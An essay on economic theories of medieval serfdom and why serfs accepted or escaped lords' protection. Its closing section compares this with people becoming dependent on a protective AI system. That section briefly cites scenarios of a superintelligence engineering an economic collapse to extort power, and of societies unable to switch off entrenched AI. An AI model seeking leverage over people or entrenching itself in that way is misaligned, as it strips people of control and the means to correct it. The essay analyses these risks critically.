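North and Thomas begin their account in the tenth century, when much of western Europe was thinly settled and good farmland was plentiful, so labour was scarce compared with land. Wars and invasions had destroyed or badly weakened central government. As a result, laws were seldom enforced beyond a settlement's own fields, and moving goods between settlements was dangerous. Under these conditions, land was valuable only if it had people to farm it and someone to guard it.

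Guarding only a few families was expensive per family, because a knight and his castle cost much the same whether they sheltered five families or fifty. As a manor grew, the cost per family fell, until at some size it started to rise again. In the model, a manor grows until guarding one more family would cost the lord more than his share of what that family would produce. After that, a growing population forms new manors on empty land.

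Protection is also what economists call a public good. A lord who drives raiders out of a valley protects every family in it, including any that refuse to pay. Each family would rather its neighbours paid, but if they all hold out, nobody pays for the defence they want. North and Thomas concluded that somebody had to force people to contribute. A peasant could therefore sensibly want a lord who made him pay, as long as the lord made his neighbours pay too. The lord already had the weapons to force payment, and they also made him the obvious person to settle disputes.

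Competition from rival lords limited what a lord could take from his serfs. A neighbour with a castle to pay for and fields to work would take in a runaway serf and was unlikely to send him back. Lords could agree not to poach one another's peasants, but each of them gained by breaking the agreement, and no ruler was strong enough to enforce it. The kings at Meerssen banned taking in another lord's man but set no fine for it, which is about what one would expect of weak governments under the model.

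### Why serfs paid in work

North and Thomas also wanted to explain why serfs paid mainly in labour, when modern landlords almost never ask for it. They compared four arrangements. A lord could pay the peasants a fixed wage in goods and keep the harvest, or take a fixed rent in goods, a share of the crop, or a share of the peasants' working time. Under any of the first three, the two sides had to agree on particular goods, such as how much barley and how many cheeses were due, and how many hens would make up for a bad barley harvest. Where there is a market, people can use prices to settle such questions. On an isolated manor with unpredictable harvests, lord and peasant would have had to haggle over them repeatedly.

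Labour dues avoided the haggling because the serf worked on the lord's land for an agreed time and the lord chose what to grow there, as the serf did on his own plot. But the lord could not dismiss the serf, who therefore had little reason to hurry. Lords had to pay for supervision, and manorial courts fined people who fell short of a day's quota. North and Thomas thought that labour dues were still the cheapest arrangement as long as markets were scarce. They thought firewood, which was owed as a fixed load, was an exception consistent with their argument. A lord burned about the same amount every year, so it was cheaper to fix the load once than to watch a man gathering sticks.

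Stefano Fenoaltea (1975), in *The Rise and Fall of A Theoretical Model*, admired the breadth of their work but rejected this part. He argued that they were wrong to consider only forms of direct barter, and that even among these, labour dues were not the easiest to negotiate. The second objection is more damaging, because the saving on negotiation was their whole reason for expecting labour dues.

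Evidence from eastern England also counts against them. If thin markets made food rents hard to agree on, such rents should be rarest in the earliest records. But Schofield, in *Conversion of rents in kind and in labour into cash*, finds them most prominent in the earliest sources, and by the twelfth century they had partly given way to labour and money. On the estates of the abbey of Bury St Edmunds, food rents were widespread in the mid-eleventh century, but after a reorganisation in the twelfth only sixteen villages still owed substantial amounts. Lords also combined different kinds of rent. At Walpole in Norfolk in 1222, a customary tenant with sixty acres owed ten shillings, four hens, twenty eggs and some ploughing.

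East Anglia had plenty of coin from the ninth and tenth centuries, so it may not be typical. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) claim more broadly, in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, that every serf society ever observed had markets for goods, land and labour, and that even poor serfs used them. The studies they cite show that serfdom survived very well alongside markets, but most concern the later Middle Ages or early modern eastern Europe and cannot show what a villager could buy in 950.

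A simpler explanation, in line with Bloch's view of Carolingian estates, is that lords had large farms of their own and needed workers more than goods such as hens. Even if North and Thomas were wrong about the form of the peasants' dues, the exchange could still have been fair.

### Protection that a lord could refuse

Fenoaltea also used historical evidence against what he called the "wholly voluntaristic and non-exploitative interpretation" of feudalism. North later gave up the claim that the arrangement was voluntary. In 1981, in a passage that Ogilvie and Carus quote, he wrote that the idea of a contract was modern and that "no voluntary agreement was involved". He kept the rest of the theory, insisting that the manor changed, and eventually disappeared, because the alternatives open to lords and serfs changed.

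This concession weakens the theory less than it seems to. North and Thomas had always said that lords forced people to pay, and a person can benefit from a tax he never agreed to. Ogilvie and Carus also deny the two claims that North and Thomas needed to establish, that serfs received protection they would otherwise have lacked and that no one could have provided it without compulsion.

They argue that a lord could shut the castle gate to people who did not pay for protection. His court could also refuse to hear a man, outlaw him or charge him a fee. If so, a lord did not have to force anybody to contribute, because he could sell his services to whoever wanted them. Lords around Vic did this in the twelfth century, as soldiers in Roman Syria had done before them.

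North and Thomas have a partial answer, since a lord who shuts his gate to one family still protects it if he keeps raiders out of the valley. But Ogilvie and Carus also point out that walls were little use against sudden raids, which made up much of the violence of the time. A family surprised in its fields could not reach the castle. The public-good argument depends far more on patrols than on walls, and it is hard to know how much a lord's men patrolled.

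Ogilvie and Carus add that princes, bishops, abbeys and towns also held courts, some of which made no distinction between serfs and free people. They conclude that serfdom was not an effective substitute for missing public institutions. This seems right for England after the 1160s, because villeins had to rely on the manor court after the royal judges barred them from a better one. The argument is weaker for Casciavola around 1100, where the villagers said that public justice was dead, although the people robbing them were neighbouring lords.

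In *State building in historical perspective*, Boix (2014) makes a more general criticism of theories that explain the state as a contract. He argues that a ruler with a monopoly of force has little reason to keep his side of the bargain. Such theories also cannot explain why one party ends up ruling the other unless they assume an earlier inequality. North and Thomas's model does assume one, since it starts with a class of people who already have armour and know how to fight, and with peasants who do not.

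### When the protector is also the threat

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson assumes that the protector is a thief. Under anarchy, "roving bandits" take whatever they find, because anything they leave will go to the next gang. People then have no reason to plant or build, and soon there is little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others away gains more by taking a regular share as tax and leaving people enough to go on producing, because he will still be there for the next harvest. Both he and his subjects are better off than under anarchy.

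This arrangement lasts only as long as the bandit expects to stay. A ruler who thinks he will soon lose power gains more by seizing everything he can. Tuscany does not fit this part of the theory very well. On Olson's reasoning, the nobles there whose estates the ruler could take back should have taken as much as possible from their peasants, yet they seem to have demanded less than their successors did. The most likely reason is that, unlike Olson's bandit, they still had a ruler above them.

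Olson's subjects are better off only by comparison with being robbed by everyone, which is a low standard. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) presents a model in which people may not be better off even by that standard. The model starts from the fact that the men and weapons a ruler needs to stop bandits work equally well for robbing peasants.

In the worked case, each peasant divides his effort between farming and guarding his crop. Without a ruler, the share of the crop he keeps from bandits equals the share of his effort he spends guarding it. He does best by splitting his effort evenly. He then grows half of what he could in perfect safety and keeps half of that, or a quarter of the full crop. Half the population farms and half are bandits.

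Now a ruler hires guards and the bandits disappear. The guards, however, are better at taking crops than the bandits were. A peasant who spends half his effort resisting them keeps only a quarter of his harvest, compared with half against the bandits. His best choice is now to spend two-thirds of his effort on hiding and defending his crop. He grows a third of what he could and keeps four-ninths of that, or 4/27, about 15 per cent of his potential harvest. He is safe from bandits but considerably poorer than before. If the guards make up more than a sixth of the population, society also produces less than it did under anarchy.

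The ruler cannot make a believable promise to take only a fixed share. If he could, peasants would stop hiding grain from him and both sides could gain. The result also depends on how good he is at seizing goods. If his men are no better at it than bandits, total output can rise, but a peasant still keeps only his quarter and the ruler gets the benefit.

Konrad and Skaperdas also disagree with North and Thomas about competition between lords. In their model, peasants cannot move, so lords do not attract them by charging less. Each lord hires warriors to seize land with the peasants on it, which forces the others to hire warriors too. If new lords can keep setting themselves up, the fighting uses up nearly everything saved by protection from bandits, and output falls almost to its level under anarchy.

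They assume that peasants cannot move, so this shows how much North and Thomas's model depends on mobility but does not prove it wrong. Both kinds of competition existed. The free landowners of Montecchio chose the abbot of San Zeno over Boniface of Canossa, while the people of Casciavola had the misfortune to live near San Casciano.

Villagers could also defend themselves, and in Konrad and Skaperdas's model they are best off when they do, as long as no larger group attacks them. But the more people share the work of a militia, the more each is tempted to leave it to others, so self-governing groups stay small. A small group near a predatory lord has to devote so much to defence that its members would be better off under him. So a villager who saw the lord as a danger might still have been right to submit.

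Skaperdas points out elsewhere that the armed guards of Brinks, the security company, could rob the customers whose money they carry. Without the threat of lawsuits and prison, only social norms would stop them. A villein could not threaten his lord with lawsuits or prison.

### One household's bargain

Some invented numbers help show where these theories differ. Suppose a household produces 100 a year. Without a lord, it expects to lose 40 to raiders, thieves and bullying neighbours, so it keeps 60. Under a lord it would lose only 10, leaving 90 before dues. It therefore gains from accepting him if his dues are below 30.

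The dues within that range depend on whether the household can go to another lord. Suppose protecting it costs a lord 8. If several lords want the household and it is free to move, a lord who asks for 25 will lose it to one who asks for 20, and the price will fall towards 8. The household then keeps almost 82. If only one lord is within reach, he can ask for 29, and the household will accept because the 61 it has left is more than 60. North and Thomas could call either outcome a mutually beneficial exchange, but in the second the lord keeps 21 of the 29 as profit.

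Now suppose the household also gave the lord its land, and its sons have stopped keeping weapons. On their own, the sons would have only 30, because they would have to find new fields or work for somebody else, and they could not defend what they earned. Life under the lord is still worth 90 before dues, so the most he can charge has risen from 30 to 60. He can demand 59 and leave them with 31, about half of what their father had before he sought a lord.

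The lord is providing no more protection than before. The father was sensible to accept, and his sons would be too, since 31 is better than 30. Yet the family has ended up far poorer. It could have avoided this if the first agreement had fixed the dues for later generations and somebody could have enforced it, or if the sons could still have moved to another lord. Many of the surviving land loans gave the heirs no such security.

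The sums change again if the lord is part of the danger. Suppose his own men cause 25 of the 40 that the household loses when it lives alone. Without him, it would lose 15 and keep 85. It still pays the 29 he asks for, because paying leaves it with 61 and refusing would leave it with 60. But it is 24 worse off than if he did not exist.

A household could accept the same dues for the same reason, and a charter could record the same agreement, whether the lord was selling protection or extorting payment. The difference depends on who was causing the losses, which a scribe working for the lord was unlikely to write down. Ogilvie and Carus believe that lords caused much of the insecurity and describe serfdom as something like a "protection racket". The complaints from Casciavola and Catalonia support this view. But Vikings were also a real threat, and a lord who robbed his own peasants might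 still keep other robbers away. No surviving record is detailed enough to work out the proportions of protection and extortion for even one village.

### Whether custom kept lords to their terms

In the example, the sons pay 59 only if the lord is free to raise the dues. If custom had fixed the dues at 20 in their father's time, the sons would still pay 20, however few alternatives they had. Custom could thus have placed a limit on lords that the ruler in Konrad and Skaperdas's model cannot place on himself.

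The best evidence comes from English manors between about 1280 and 1300. Villein land was subject to both the lord's will and manorial custom, as Campbell notes, and no outside judge would settle conflicts between the two. If lords followed custom anyway, that is fairly strong evidence that it constrained them.

Kanzaka found that custom was the main influence on rents in four counties, Cambridgeshire, Huntingdonshire, Oxfordshire and Warwickshire. Villeins there usually paid less than free tenants whose rents followed the market. The power of lords mattered more than custom only on church estates in Huntingdonshire, where lords had used it to impose heavy labour services.

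Other historians have reached similar conclusions. Most now accept that by about 1300 villeins' cash rents were far below the commercial rate, and Bailey cites John Hatcher's 1981 reassessment of English serfdom among the studies behind this view. Bailey's own work on tallage is a harder test, because in law this tax had no limit. He has not found a single case of a lord imposing it as an exceptional demand, and many manors did not have it at all. At Walsham-le-Willows in Suffolk the villeins themselves decided how much to give a new lord, and in 1361 the clerk noted that the sum was neither fixed nor at the lord's will.

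Tallage was still a real burden where lords collected it regularly. On the large estates Bailey examined, it typically added between a quarter and a half to the fixed cash rents. At Bishop's Cleeve in Gloucestershire, a standard holding paid 22 shillings in rent and 4 in tallage, while at Upton in Northamptonshire tallage added 59 per cent. Kanzaka found that villeins' rents were still below the market level when tallage was included.

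Custom did not always stop lords from raising their demands. In 1278–79 the yearly tallage on the earl of Norfolk's villeins at Forncett rose 45 per cent, from £6 13s. 4d. to £9 13s. 4d., and it stayed there. The abbey of Crowland raised the sums it took from three Cambridgeshire manors in the 1310s. Bailey cannot tell whether the villeins negotiated these increases or had to accept them, but they seem to have paid, since the accounts show no arrears. Custom probably made increases rarer and slower, but an increase that villeins failed to resist became the new custom.

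North and Thomas's account of the thirteenth century fits poorly with their definition of a contract. Prices rose steeply, so the fixed money payments that many lords had accepted in place of labour lost much of their value. Lords responded by refusing money and demanding labour again, and they generally made the obligations heavier and recorded them in more detail. North and Thomas treat this as an efficient adjustment within the lords' acknowledged rights. But if one side may add to the other's obligations and the other cannot reduce them, the terms are not fixed in the way their definition requires. Kanzaka's evidence for custom supports their theory better than this part of their own account does.

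Low rents also do not show that villeins were paying a fair price for protection. By 1280 England's population had long been growing and land was scarce, which pushed up market rents. Villeins' rents lagged behind because custom was slow to change. By then their payments made more sense as rent for land than as a fee for defence, since the king's government had taken over much of the work of keeping order. Whether that rent was fair depends partly on how the lord had got the land. A villein at Meldreth in Cambridgeshire may have been paying a low rent for fields that his ancestors had owned before 1066.

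Custom restrained lords much less where they had more freedom to use force, as they did near the castles of eleventh-century Catalonia, where some peasants' dues more than doubled. Ogilvie and Carus say that strong landlords could ignore custom and many did. But they also report that in most of the serf societies historians have studied, serfs chose their own crops and could sell their holdings or leave them to their children, usually with the lord's permission, which was almost automatic. Lords evidently found it worthwhile to leave serfs considerable control over their farms, perhaps because a family that expected to keep a field would look after it.

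## What decided whether serfs could leave

In the household example, the sons' dues could rise to 59 because they had no other lord to go to. The Black Death should have given people like them a choice of lords. It killed between 30 and 60 per cent of the population in most parts of Europe from 1348 to 1350, according to Ogilvie and Carus, and lords who had turned away tenants before the plague now had empty farms. Serfdom faded in most of western Europe over the next century and a half. But east of the river Elbe, and later in Russia, lords tightened their hold on peasants, many of whom had been free.

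When labour is scarce, a peasant gets better offers from elsewhere, but his lord also has a stronger reason to stop him from accepting them.

### Free land and unfree peasants

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar explained why scarcity might lead to bondage. Most economists still begin with the published version, *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970).

He imagined a country with good land for everyone, where farming needs only land and labour. Suppose a family on its own plot produces 100 a year. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than 100, and a landowner who pays 100 has nothing left. Suppose the government then gives all the land to a small class of owners. The peasants have to work for one of them, but each extra family still adds about 100 to an estate's output, so the owners bid against one another until pay is close to 100 again. The bidding stops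 only when the government also forbids the peasants to move, which lets an owner keep everything a family produces beyond what it needs to survive.

Domar considered three elements, free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work, and concluded that "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously". The northern United States had free land and free farmers but few landlords living on rent. In a crowded country, free peasants and idle landlords can coexist because land is scarce enough to earn rent without compulsion.

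He also explained why a lord might keep serfs even if free workers produced more. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and costs 70 in wages, while a serf produces 80 and costs 40 to keep. Freeing the serf would gain the lord 20 in output but cost him 30 more. If the population then grows until wages fall to 50, freeing the serf costs only 10 more, so the lord does better with free workers, though they are poor.

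Domar took the idea from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of how Russian peasants became serfs. Between 1492 and 1595, Moscow spent fifty years at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and fought the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. Taxes could not pay for such large armies, so the government gave its soldiers land and expected the peasants on it to support them. The peasants were still free to leave, and many did. Moscow's conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and people fled there from high taxes, Tatar raids and Ivan the Terrible's persecutions.

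The soldiers also lost peasants to the great magnates, who attracted them with privileges and protection. A Russian peasant of 1550 could therefore improve his position by finding a more powerful protector, if he could still move. The magnates favoured free movement because it brought them peasants, while the soldiers, who were losing them, opposed it. Ivan and the civil wars of 1598 to 1613 weakened the magnates, which left the peasants without powerful allies on this question. The government restricted their movement step by step, and the law code of 1649 completed the process by abolishing the time limit for landowners to reclaim runaways.

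Kliuchevsky thought that debts to landlords had already stopped most peasants from leaving. Domar found this puzzling, since a government would hardly need to forbid people to leave if their debts made leaving impossible. His objection is a good one, although debt may have held some families while others left.

The theory's weak point is that Domar took the government's behaviour as given. He admitted that free land was neither sufficient nor necessary for serfdom. Without a government willing to bind the peasants, free land produced independent farmers, and in eighteenth-century Ukraine lords imposed serfdom after free land had run out. Jonathan Conning, in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, turned the hypothesis into a formal model and also considered who owned the land to begin with, because empty land doesn't help peasants if its owner can keep them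 off it.

### Brenner's reply

In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), the historian Robert Brenner argued that supply and demand could not explain who was free. He was arguing mainly against Michael Postan, a historian of medieval England whose conclusion was nearly the opposite of Domar's. Postan thought that English peasants accepted heavier burdens in the thirteenth century because too many of them were competing for land. In his account, lords had to compete for tenants after the plague and gave up their controls one by one.

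Brenner objected that this treats a serf's dues as an ordinary rent. Before a market can set a rent, somebody has to settle who owns the field and whether the lord may control his tenant's marriage, movements and dealings in land. A lord who has such control can charge more than scarcity alone would allow. In Brenner's view, struggles between lords and peasants settled these questions, and population had no consistent effect on who won.

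He compared countries across Europe, where populations rose and fell at much the same times but peasants' fortunes differed widely. What happened to peasants in each country after the Black Death was "a question of power, indeed of force", in a phrase that Ogilvie and Carus quote. As they summarise his argument, the outcome depended on how well lords and peasants each organised and which side the state took. Western rulers protected peasants in order to tax them, while eastern rulers enforced the lords' controls for a share of the proceeds.

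The comparison rules out any theory in which population alone determined whether serfs could leave. But Brenner's explanation risks becoming circular if the only sign that lords were powerful is that they won. To avoid this, a historian needs evidence of power that does not depend on the outcome, such as who approved taxes or supplied the army. Domar had that kind of evidence for Russia. Brenner and Domar also agree more than their reputations suggest, since both thought that lords could bind scarce workers only with the state's support.

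### A model with both effects

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both effects of scarcity together. An employer meets a worker who owns nothing. The employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything that leaves the worker worse off if he refuses, including guards and a friendly court. Each additional unit of guns costs more than the last. The employer then offers a wage for a good harvest and may threaten punishment for a bad one.

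The worker can refuse and leave. He then gets his outside option, *ū*, which is what life elsewhere is worth to him, minus *g*, the harm the employer's guns do him on the way out. He therefore accepts an offer if

expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ *ū* − *g*.

If he accepts, he chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes a good harvest more likely. A good harvest yields an amount *x*, which sells at price *P*, so it is worth *Px* to the employer.

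In the model, employers use the most force on workers with bad alternatives, even though workers with good ones are more tempted to leave. Each unit of guns lets the employer cut the wage for a good harvest by one unit. This saves him an average of half a unit a year if the harvest is good in half of all years, but 0.9 if it is good in nine years out of ten. Because hard work makes good harvests more likely, guns are most profitable when people work hard, and it is cheapest to get hard work from people who have nowhere better to go. Better alternatives therefore help a worker directly and also lead his employer to use less force.

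If plague kills many workers, less grain reaches the market, its price rises, and an employer gains more by forcing people to work hard. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour demand effect, and it captures Domar's idea. But the survivors can also earn more elsewhere, which raises *ū* and reduces coercion. This outside option effect is close to Postan's account.

How much force employers use depends on the gap between what a harvest is worth and what life elsewhere is worth to the worker. Suppose the harvest was worth 100 before the plague and life elsewhere 40, a gap of 60. If the plague raises the value of the harvest to 120 and of life elsewhere to 50, the gap widens to 70 and employers use more force. If the value of life elsewhere rises to 75 instead, the gap narrows to 45 and they use less.

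A serf who escapes may end up under another armed lord, so each lord's weapons also make escape less attractive to his neighbours' serfs. Lords could therefore keep one another's serfs from leaving without any agreement to do so.

In a variant of the model, the employer has to buy his guns before he knows whether he will find a worker. A scarcity of workers then makes guns a worse investment, because they are more likely to go unused. This seems relevant to a medieval lord, who had to maintain his castle and its garrison even if plague had killed half the village.

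Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that employers do not compete to attract workers, partly because serfs were often tied to the land. That is a strong assumption for Europe in 1350, when the dispute was about whether lords could keep serfs tied. Ogilvie and Carus call the model a major advance but object that each employer in it acts alone, while real lords used force together, often through the state. Acemoglu and Wolitzky had anticipated this objection and found that their results also hold when employers use force collectively. The model still does not explain why some governments helped lords use force together and others did not.

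### Europe after the Black Death

England's government did try to hold workers in place. An ordinance of 1349 made leaving a job early punishable by prison, and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered workers to accept the wages usual before the plague. The laws applied to free workers as well as villeins and were in effect an agreement among employers that the king enforced. But a farmer who risked losing his crop for lack of workers had a strong reason to secretly pay more. Parliament added restrictions under Richard II (1377–99), but Domar judged them half-hearted and ineffective.

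He conceded that his hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining what happened in England after 1348. He suggested that the plague had divided the landowners because it killed a larger share of peasants on some estates than on others. Lords who had lost the most wanted peasants to be free to move, at least for a while, and lords who had lost the fewest did not. He also considered whether lords had turned to sheep, which need a lot of land and few people, but England's legal exports of wool and cloth fell from 12 million pounds in weight in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

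England before the plague also does not fit Domar's theory, because its judges were defining villeinage more sharply as the population grew. Domar counted the decline of western serfdom by 1300, when the population was large, as a success for the theory.

In the East, scarce labour had once made peasants freer. German lords who conquered Slavic lands in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries needed settlers, and Munro (2013), in *Late-Medieval Agriculture*, explains that these lords attracted peasants from the West with freedoms that few had at home. Many of the native Slavic, Prussian and Baltic peasants remained unfree. From the fifteenth century, lords there began to bind the settlers' descendants as well.

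| Place and period | Labour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1200–1300 | Plentiful | Judges defined villeinage more sharply |
| England, 1350–1500 | Scarce | Villeinage faded |
| East of the Elbe, 1150–1300 | Scarce | Lords offered settlers unusual freedom |
| East of the Elbe, 1400–1650 | Scarce | Lords bound settlers' descendants |
| Russia, 1550–1649 | Scarce | The state bound peasants to estates |

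Scarcity therefore had opposite effects in the same region at different times. Something else must have changed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to western Europe's growing demand for eastern grain, which made a serf's work more valuable, and to the weakness of eastern towns, which left him few alternatives. This is plausible, but they measured neither effect. Export demand seems a weak explanation for Russia, where, according to Domar, the government mainly needed to support its army.

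### Bohemian villages in 1757

The effect of scarcity is hard to separate from that of politics by comparing countries, because both differ between countries. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, instead compared villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, where all lords were subject to the same laws. Their source, a 1757 tax register, has usable figures for 11,336 villages, more than 95 per cent of the total. The average village owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week, or about two days per household, though 16 per cent of villages owed none.

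The researchers measured scarcity by arable land per household, which averaged about 8.6 hectares. To reduce the risk that some other local change had affected both land and labour dues, they matched 5,199 of the villages to a register of 1654 and used the earlier landholdings to predict those of 1757.

Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. Where households had little land, 10 per cent more land went with almost 4 per cent more days of human labour, and the effect faded as holdings grew. The effect was much stronger when the researchers included the work of draught animals. On that measure, 10 per cent more land went with at least 5 per cent more labour in nearly 95 per cent of the villages. Klein and colleagues suggest that lords could more easily check whether a serf had brought his horses than whether he was working hard.

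The Bohemian study concludes that Domar was right once politics is held constant, but its results may have another explanation. Bohemian lords set a household's labour dues by the size of its holding, and only the largest holdings owed work with animals. A village of large farms would therefore have owed more labour, especially with animals, even if labour scarcity had no influence on the lord. Using the landholdings of 1654 does not remove this problem, because farm sizes changed so little. The study is good evidence that land and forced labour went together, but weaker evidence that scarcity was the reason.

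It also cannot show why Bohemians became serfs, since nearly all the villagers were already bound in 1757. A serf needed his lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate.

Klein and colleagues cite a case in which a shortage of tenants brought a serf a temporary gain. After the Thirty Years War (1618–48), Bohemian lords had many deserted farms and offered timber and lower rents to anyone who would take one on. In 1684 Gottfriedt Vllrich of Ludvíkov received one more year at a reduced rent. He was to pay the full dues "when the community there is completely filled again". By then his lord would no longer need to attract tenants, and Vllrich could not leave without permission.

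### Rival lords and the state

North and Thomas, whose contract theory relied on competition between lords, thought that this competition had protected serfs in the West and that a strong central authority had removed it in the East. Their account of the West fits England after 1348 fairly well. They also correctly identified the loss of competition as the mechanism in the East, but this loss did not require a strong ruler.

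North and Thomas saw that agreements among lords to return runaways tend to break down unless somebody punishes the lords who cheat. Klein and colleagues describe the Bohemian state as a referee that let lords commit to not competing with one another. The state required them to return runaways and to punish those who came back.

Serfdom could be enforced without a strong king. Poland had a weak king and a powerful parliament of nobles, and its peasants became serfs. Ogilvie and Carus find that lords generally had more power over serfs where the ruler was weak, because he needed the nobles to grant his taxes and pay his debts. A ruler who had other income, such as taxes on mines, or the support of the towns could better resist the nobles. In England, where the royal government was stronger than in Poland, villeinage disappeared.

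Whom the ruler depended on seems to have mattered more. In both Russia and England, the smaller landowners wanted restrictions most. Domar cites Postan's view that they were probably the main force behind Richard II's labour laws, since the magnates could look after themselves. The tsar could not fight without his smaller landowners and had little except land and peasants to pay them with. When their leaders negotiated in 1610 and 1611 to put a Polish prince on the throne, they demanded that the treaty forbid peasants to move. English kings paid for their wars largely through taxes and loans, so they had less reason to give small landowners what they wanted.

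This explanation draws on Brenner's argument about the state and Domar's about armies. It also fits Catalonia, where the Crown first gave way to the nobles and later sided with serfs who had fought for it. It is harder to test on Germany's many small states, where rulers differed greatly in what they needed from their nobles.

### Towns, neighbours and royal courts

By a common medieval custom, a serf who lived in a town for a year and a day became free. Munro thinks it logical that lords near growing towns had to treat their serfs better, but finds little evidence that they did, especially in England. After the plague, taking a vacant farm under another lord was probably more realistic for most villeins than working in a town workshop, since they already knew how to farm.

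Towns in eastern Europe offered serfs less. Only 3 or 4 per cent of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people in the later eighteenth century, compared with 17 to 19 per cent of western Europeans. Most Bohemian towns also stood on lords' estates, and their inhabitants faced many of the same restrictions as villagers. Townsmen also tried to stop serfs from competing with them in crafts and trade. Klein and colleagues found almost no sign that access to towns reduced forced labour. Villages with better access to the larger towns outside their own estate owed more of it, perhaps because lords could sell their produce there. They are cautious about cause and effect, but the result counts against the assumption that a nearby town always weakened a lord.

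A serf's neighbours also had reason to stop him from leaving. In Russia the village was collectively responsible for its taxes, so when several families left, the rest had to pay their share until the next census. Village communities therefore objected to departures. In Bohemia and other eastern lands, the village had to make up any labour that a missing serf owed, and Ogilvie and Carus report that village officials often pursued runaways on the lord's behalf. The richer peasants, who usually ran the village, had the most to lose if the lord turned against it.

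Royal courts made only a limited difference. In France, the Parlement of Paris, the king's highest court, challenged the nobles' manorial courts from the later thirteenth century and supported peasants' property rights. English royal judges left disputes over villein land to the manor, yet villeinage disappeared in England too. Munro argues that English manorial courts helped to weaken villeinage once villagers dominated them, because lords found it difficult to break customs that the courts had recorded.

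In Prussia, serfs could appeal to the state's courts against their lords, and serfdom lasted until the early nineteenth century. When the state abolished it, former serfs received land and were released from forced labour, but they had to pay their former lords compensation over decades.

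## What the history suggests about seeking protection from a stronger AI

A medieval farmer who could not defend himself looked for someone stronger to protect him. People may do something similar with artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose AI systems attack a small firm day and night, probing its software for flaws and forging messages from its suppliers. The staff cannot keep up, so the owner gives another AI system control of the firm's payments, email and computers. A family might also turn to an AI in a dispute with an insurer whose AI can analyze the policy better than any lawyer the family can afford. In both cases, people escape one powerful system, or its owner, by depending on another.

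*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) proposes a much more modest form of protection, a program that would warn its user about online services with risky privacy policies and suggest safer ones. The user could look at its reasons and overrule it. A user who stopped using it would lose very little, so the program has little in common with a lord. The medieval comparison matters more when doing without the protector would be dangerous.

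### Comparisons with feudalism

The closest comparison predates today's AI systems. In *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism*, the security expert Schneier (2012) argued that computer users were becoming the vassals of companies such as Apple and Google. People had installed their own antivirus software and looked after their own data. The companies now did this for them, usually better, but users could not check how and had trouble moving their data to a rival. Schneier mentions a Kindle owner whom Amazon cut off for living in the wrong country.

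Bruce Schneier's essay *You Have No Control Over Security on the Feudal Internet* describes how medieval people pledged allegiance to a lord in exchange for protection, the lords realised that they had all the power, and "peasants were tied to their land and became serfs". Schneier wanted governments to restrain technology companies the way he thought centralised states and the rule of law had restrained lords.

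Schneier admitted in 2012 that "European history was never this simple", and the simplification affects his remedy because strong governments did not reliably help dependants. Roman emperors ordered landowners to return runaway coloni, and English royal judges created new remedies for free men that villeins could not use. A law regulating AI companies might likewise do most for customers who were still fairly independent. For example, a new right to sue might do nothing for people who had already agreed not to sue.

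Writers on AI have mostly applied the language of feudalism to its owners. In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, Stiefenhofer (2025) warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls its infrastructure. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies with such AI would lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people.

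In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt engineers an economic collapse and then demands supreme power over the United States in return for a rescue plan. The scheme is much like the protection racket that Ogilvie and Carus saw in serfdom. Carvalho thinks the yogurt is best understood as the human elite who will control AI.

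*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a bargain with the AI itself, in which people let an AGI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and become "happy slaves". These people want relief from making decisions, whereas the man in the Tours formula wanted food and protection.

Littlejohn complains in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* that many people use the feudal metaphor but few have given it the historical analysis it deserves, which seems fair. These writers are mainly concerned with companies, the owners of AI, or AI in general. Applying the history of commendation to an AI that people choose as their protector goes further than they do, and is an inference from the medieval evidence.

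### Leaving after years of dependence

In the household example, the sons could be made to pay twice as much as their father because they had lost their land and stopped keeping weapons. Users of an AI protector could lose their alternatives in a similar way, even if nobody planned it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how an economy might become dependent on AI. Firms adopt AI to keep pace with competitors that already use it. Business then moves too fast for people to follow, so firms need still more AI and give it more important decisions. Switching it off becomes increasingly disruptive, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking a collapse.

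*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation in this position might still have legal authority over the system and physical access to it. The organisation could stop the system at any time but would have nothing to replace it with. On this account, "a nominal right to withdraw" is not enough if people cannot undo the arrangement in practice. Louis the Pious gave men a right of this kind when he set out grounds for leaving a lord, but a man who left still had to find food for the winter.

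The paper recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. In the household example, this would mean the sons keep some land and go on practising with their weapons. Such precautions cost money every year and look wasteful as long as the protector behaves well. A firm under pressure to cut costs would probably drop them first.

Alternatives might also improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control slowly rather than in a sudden takeover, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, competing systems would have time to catch up, and a dissatisfied user might find a replacement. Western serfs gained similarly when the Black Death left other lords short of tenants.

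### People not yet born

Today a parent generally cannot sign a contract that binds a child for life. This rule may protect children less than it seems to, because the medieval land loans could leave a family's children legally free but without a farm of their own.

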